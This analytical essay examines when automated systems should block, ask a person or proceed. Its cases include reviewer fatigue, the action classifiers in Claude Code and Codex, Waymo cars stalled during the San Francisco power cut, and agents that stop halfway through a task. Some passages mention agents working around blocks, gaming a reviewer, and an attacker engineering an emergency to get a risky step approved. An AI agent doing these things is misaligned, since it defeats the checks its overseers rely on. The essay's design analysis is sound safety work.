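Asking a human to review too many actions can make a system less safe. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who is fully reliable for a set number of reviews and then gets worse with each one, down to a catch rate of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews and 125 mostly difficult actions, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while the best policy sent 64% of actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Reviewing everything did worse because routine requests used up the attention that dangerous ones needed. Turan assumed the rate of decline rather than measuring it in people, so the simulation can't establish how many reviews are too many for a real reviewer.

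According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a person. The tester study suggests that cutting the number of prompts in a session won't be enough, since even 17% is far below the break-even point. Questions may have to become rare enough that people stop approving them out of habit.

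Asking users to approve whole plans is one way to ask fewer questions. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people take plans more seriously than single commands. A plan can also settle what the user wants before the agent acts, but it can't settle what an unfamiliar script will do. Approving "remove old build files" doesn't tell the user what `./tools/prune.sh --deep` deletes. Some questions therefore have to come later, and in *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 participants preferred being asked at points during a task to checking only at the end.

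Letting users decide in advance when they want to be asked worked badly in Yan's experiment. In one group, 35 people each set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who judged every action, though the study can't show why.

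### Asking a stronger model

A model can review every case without tiring or interrupting anyone. In the tester study, auto mode's block rate didn't change with the length of the session. If a model reviewer caught 89% of dangerous actions and refused no harmless ones, asking it would be the best choice when the probability of harm was between about 0.006 and 0.042, even if the loss from a question were still 0.5.

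That 89% comes from commands that were plainly dangerous. On the deliberately ambiguous requests that Ji and colleagues used, an earlier version of auto mode's classifier blocked a slightly smaller share of dangerous actions than of harmless ones, so its verdicts there did not help tell the two apart. A model reviewer avoids fatigue, but it still needs evidence about what the action will do and what the user wanted.

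### Giving a reason with each block

A block does less harm if the agent can find another acceptable way to do the task. Trębacz and colleagues report that when Codex is told why an action was refused, it finds an acceptable solution in more than half of cases. Claude Code stops to ask a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

If recovery halves the average loss from a false block in the example, from 1 to 0.5, blocking becomes better than permitting at a probability of harm of about 0.005 instead of 0.01. Asking, with its loss of 0.5, is never the best choice, however good the reviewer. Easy recovery therefore strengthens the case for a default-to-unsafe rule and weakens the case for interrupting a person. But the agent can recover only if there is another way to do the job. If the user needs that particular script to run, the loss from a false block stays at 1.

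### How much caution people will tolerate

Nobody has published a direct measurement of how a system's strictness affects the protection it provides in daily use. A convincing study would randomly assign developers to get about five, 20 or 50 questions a day while they do their own work for several weeks. Researchers would record how many people in each group switch the checks off or write very broad rules, and how many harmless actions each group refuses.

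They would also have to measure how many dangerous requests people catch. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors to see whether users notice them, and tracking whether people disagree with the agent less over time. As in Anthropic's study, the planted commands must never run. They must also be rare enough not to put people on alert. If each person sees one planted command, each group would need about 400 people to measure the catch rate to within five percentage points.

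If people in the 50-question group switched the checks off no more often than those in the five-question group, the claim that questions drive users away would be wrong. If the share of people switching them off rose steeply somewhere between five and 50 questions, designers would know roughly how many they could ask before losing many users. The trial should include another group that gets blocks with reasons instead of questions, because a default-to-unsafe rule can block an action without asking the user.

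## Whether refusing to act is itself safe

Blocking and abstaining are safe only if the system does no harm while it isn't acting. In the expected-cost rule, *B* is the harm a block itself causes, and most of the calculations so far set it to zero. Whether zero is realistic depends on where the system is when it stops.

### A rover that can wait

Refusing to move does little or no harm when the machine is a rover on Mars. NASA's Perseverance can drive without step-by-step instructions from Earth. Its navigation software builds a height map from camera images and tests possible paths across it. Calculating exactly how six wheels on a jointed suspension would settle on rough ground takes too long, so the software uses the highest and lowest ground each wheel could touch to calculate the worst possible tilt and the smallest possible clearance. It rejects a path if the worst case breaks a limit,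 even if the rover would probably cross safely. If no path passes, the rover stops and waits for instructions.

The rover follows a default-to-unsafe rule, and its fallback, stopping, does almost no harm. There is no traffic behind it, and its electricity comes from decaying plutonium, so it can wait for a long time. If an unnecessary stop loses one day of driving and a failed mission loses 2,000 days, the rover should refuse any path with more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of ending the mission.

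### The San Francisco power cut

A car in traffic is different because other people need the road it stops on. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, told the state's utilities commission that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. (Waymo, 2026).

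The cars' rule was to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop. A car could also ask a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go, and then wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks early on, out of caution, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

They also worked for the first few hours of this one. Some lights were out by noon, but the number of requests didn't rise far above normal until about 5 p.m. Answers then slowed, and some cars waited for them at dark junctions, which added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. The Voice of San Francisco reports that, at a city hearing in March 2026, the company said it hadn't paused immediately because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations.

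A system that decides most cases by itself can still block streets when it stops for the rest. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day, but Waymo also recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car needed outside help. Some of those stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Even if all of them had happened at dark lights, the cars would have crossed more than four lights for every long stop.

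*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight on the day of a power cut, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another delayed a public transit vehicle by 41 minutes. Firefighters at a burning substation had to move a Waymo to make room for more crews. The city concedes it can't easily separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, but these three cases are specific enough to show that a stopped car can be dangerous.

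Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, because its cars were still on the road even though they were taking no new passengers. The company's emergency hotline was also overloaded. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority.

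### Why the questions arrive together

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars. The assistants answer requests from the cars rather than watching them continuously. A small team can serve a large fleet as long as the cars have different problems at different times. One car might meet a fallen branch in the morning, and another might meet roadworks in the afternoon. But the cars share their software, so an event that leads one car to request help can lead hundreds to do so at once.

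Suppose a company has 1,000 cars and ten assistants, and each question takes a minute to answer. The assistants can handle 600 questions an hour. On an ordinary day, each car sends one question every ten hours, so about 100 questions arrive per hour and waits are short.

During a power cut, each car meets a doubtful light after every 30 minutes of driving. If answers were instant, the cars would ask 2,000 questions an hour, but the assistants can answer only 600. A queue grows until the waiting slows the cars' questions to that rate, so each car asks once every 100 minutes. It drives for 30 of those minutes and waits for the other 70, so about 700 of the 1,000 cars are stopped at any moment.

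Preventing this would take more than 30 assistants, most of whom would have nothing to do on ordinary days. But if each car asked for help only once every two hours of driving, the original ten would be enough. The average rate of abstention is a poor guide to how many reviewers a system needs, because the same average can come from questions spread evenly over time or from many arriving in a single evening.

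The real situation can be worse than the example. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants may have had to free particular cars first, which is hard if they handle each car separately. The same event can also cut off the reviewers. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that mobile service failed and the cars lost contact with their base, although Waymo itself attributes the problem to the number of requests.

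Outsiders can't check how much spare capacity companies have for remote assistance. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), seven companies answered a senator's questions about remote assistance, but none disclosed how often its assistants intervene.

Many software agents can also stop at the same time. Claude Code blocks an action if its classifier doesn't return a usable result, so a failure of the classifier service would block actions in every auto mode session that depends on it.

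### Asking once for the whole fleet

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. This is a better remedy than hiring enough assistants for the worst evening. Traffic differs at each junction, but requests from hundreds of cars depend partly on whether the power is out, and a person can answer that once for all of them.

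Commentators disagreed about how to fix the failure. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that less human intervention would make the cars safer. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Riggs has the better case for a power cut, because the cars already had a workable rule for traffic lights that are out. After an earthquake, they might encounter cracked roads, fallen wires and people directing traffic by hand. The cars would still need reviewers then, because marking a region on the map wouldn't settle how to handle each of these.

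Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The timing supports him, because the lights had been out for hours before the queue formed, so Waymo had time to reduce the number of cars or questions.

California has since limited response times. Under the rules announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, companies must respond to emergency workers' calls within 30 seconds, and local officials can electronically order driverless cars out of an area. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that companies then have two minutes to direct their fleets to leave. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy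 Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

Three days later, heavy traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of Waymo cars in San Francisco's Presidio, where an order to leave wouldn't have helped because they had no way out. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that some ran out of power and needed towing. Unlike the rover, a car that waits long enough can lose the ability to move.

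### Keeping a place to stop

A system can avoid some of these problems by planning a good place to stop before it needs one. *FASTER* (Tordesillas, Lopez and colleagues, 2020) describes a planner that does this for small drones and ground robots. The planner uses sensor data to divide space into free, occupied and unknown areas. If a drone plans only through known free space, it has to plan a stop before the unknown area begins, which slows the whole flight. Treating unknown space as free allows a faster flight, but the drone may find an obstacle too late to avoid it.

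FASTER calculates two paths at every update. The first leads towards the goal through both free and unknown space. The second branches off it a short way ahead, stays in free space and brings the drone to a stop. The drone follows the first path towards the branching point while the planner looks for a new pair. If the planner finds one, the drone switches to it; otherwise, the drone takes the branch and stops.

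Suppose a drone is flying at 7.8 metres per second, the highest speed in the tests, and can slow down by 5 metres per second every second. It needs

7.8² / (2 × 5) ≈ 6 metres

to stop. If the next 10 metres are clear, the branching point can be up to 4 metres ahead, which gives the planner about half a second. If the sensors reveal more clear space during that time, the planner moves the branching point forward and the drone never has to brake.

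Tordesillas and colleagues report that their planner, FASTER, flies a drone about twice as fast as earlier methods. It permits unknown space in the long-range plan but commits the drone only to space that the sensors have shown to be free. FASTER is therefore a default-to-unsafe rule, but it avoids much of the usual loss of speed because it prepares a stop without carrying it out.

The method requires the stopping place to stay free, which is easier to ensure among walls than among pedestrians. On a road, the place must also be harmless to other people, and the middle of a dark junction isn't, even if it is free of obstacles. A car could apply the same idea by asking for confirmation while it can still reach a free kerb, and by entering a junction only if it can get out on the other side. During the power cut, Waymo eventually directed its cars to pull over and park. But FASTER, as described,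 plans for one vehicle, and hundreds of cars can't all rely on the same few metres of kerb.

### Tasks that are worse half done

Software agents can also stop at a point that leaves the user worse off. Liu and colleagues, whose benchmark tests whether agents know when to abstain, give the example of a user who asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. Some agents cancelled the flight first, found that no suitable seat was available and then reported the problem. By then the user had no flight, and reporting the problem did not restore the old booking.

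The order of the two steps determines what happens if the agent stops between them.

| Where the agent stops | If it cancels first | If it books first |
|---|---|---|
| Before either step | Old flight | Old flight |
| Between the steps | No flight | Both flights |
| After both steps | New flight | New flight |

Paying for two flights may be expensive, but the user can still travel. An agent can do better by checking for a seat before it changes anything. Liu and colleagues sort the tools in their benchmark into those that look things up, those that check something and those that change something. An agent that leaves the tools that change something until last has more chances to stop without doing harm.

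This matters for action classifiers because many of them judge one action at a time. A classifier might permit the cancellation because the user asked for it, then block the new booking because the price is suspiciously high. Each decision looks sensible, but together they leave the user with no booking. Such a block becomes more likely as tasks get longer. If a classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls, as Anthropic reported for auto mode, and its errors are independent, a task with 100 harmless calls has a 33% chance of at least one false block.

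A snapshot can undo a half-finished change to local files, but it often can't undo one on an outside service. For those changes, the classifier would have to judge the linked steps together before the agent takes the first one, and make sure that the agent can either finish or get back to an acceptable state. Similarly, the rover in the Mars simulations had to have a safe way back.

### What an agent does after a block

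Letting the agent try a safer way after a block is useful when a task is half finished, because the agent can still complete it differently or undo what it has done. But retrying also gives the agent another chance to do damage, so Claude Code tells the agent not to work around the block and asks a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. Codex ends a run after repeated refusals, partly to discourage the agent from gaming the reviewer.

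If false blocks were independent and occurred at the 0.4% rate, an agent that did only harmless things would get three in a row about once in 16 million calls, and would reach 20 in total after about 5,000. Three blocks in a row would then be strong evidence that the agent was doing something wrong.

But false blocks may also come in clusters. On the ambiguous requests that Ji and colleagues used, auto mode wrongly blocked 31.9% of the harmless actions that reached its classifier. At that rate, a harmless agent would get three false blocks in a row after about 44 calls on average. An unfamiliar deployment tool could also trigger three in a row if the classifier misjudged every command that used it. Reaching the limit of three is therefore a good reason to ask a person, who can tell a misbehaving agent from a classifier error, but it is much weaker evidence that the agent should be shut down.

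But when Claude Code runs without an interactive screen, as it does in many automated jobs, it has nobody to ask and ends the process after the same number of blocks. This is the right response if the agent is following an attacker's instructions, but if the agent has taken a website offline to upgrade it and is then blocked from restarting it, the site could stay down until morning. An automated job that makes linked changes needs a recovery step that works even after the agent has stopped, such as a separate program that restores the last working version. The classifier can check that program before the job begins, when a refusal does no harm.

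### When refusal is a safe default

The harm of a block, *B*, has two parts. Let *h* be the harm of the state in which the block leaves things, and *b* the harm for each minute that the system stays stopped. If it stays stopped for *w* minutes, blocking is better than permitting when

*p* × *C* > *V* + *h* + *b* × *w*.

Refusal is therefore a safe default when the system can stop in an acceptable state and waiting there is brief or does little harm. The rover meets both conditions. So does a coding agent that hasn't changed anything yet, unless its task is urgent.

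For a car in a junction, let *C* be 1,000, *V* 1, *h* 0 and *b* 0.1. If the probability of harm from going is 0.003, the left side is 3. The car should refuse to go if it can take another route within 20 minutes, and go otherwise. With a perfect reviewer, asking is worthwhile if *b* × *w* is less than about *p* × *C*, which limits the wait to 30 minutes. The wait in the example with ten assistants was 70 minutes, longer than this limit. A company could send each car an estimate of the current wait, so that it asks only when an answer is likely to come in time.

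*b* also grows with the number of stopped cars, because an ambulance has much more trouble getting through a street with 20 stalled cars than a street with one. A threshold chosen for a single car is therefore too cautious when a whole fleet faces the same problem.

The formula can permit an action halfway through a task that it would have blocked at the start. Suppose a replacement booking has a 10% chance of being a mistake that does 100 units of harm, so its expected harm is 10. With a *V* of 1, a classifier should block the booking if the user still has the old flight. If the agent has already cancelled that flight, and being stranded would do 50 units of harm, the classifier should permit the same booking. An attacker could exploit this by getting the agent to create an emergency and then offering a risky way out. It is safer to judge both steps before the cancellation, when *h* is still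 zero.

| Case | Harm from stopping | Position it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Rover facing ground it can't assess | Lost driving time | Block |
| Drone with a reserved stopping path | Usually a short delay | Block entry into unknown space, but plan through it |
| One car unsure at one dark light | A short delay for other traffic | Abstain and ask |
| Hundreds of cars in a power cut | Blocked streets and delayed ambulances | Permit crossing as at a four-way stop, unless the car detects a hazard |
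| Agent that hasn't changed anything yet | Delay | Block, or abstain if a good reviewer is available |
| Agent between two linked changes | An unfinished and possibly harmful state | Permit the second change if the classifier approved both in advance; otherwise undo the first or ask |

The power cut supports permitting only because the cars had a sound rule for unlit traffic lights and could detect most of the traffic around them. In an emergency with no such rule, a fleet has to rely on stopping, and it is best to stop early, while there is still free space at the kerb and the assistants can still respond to every car.
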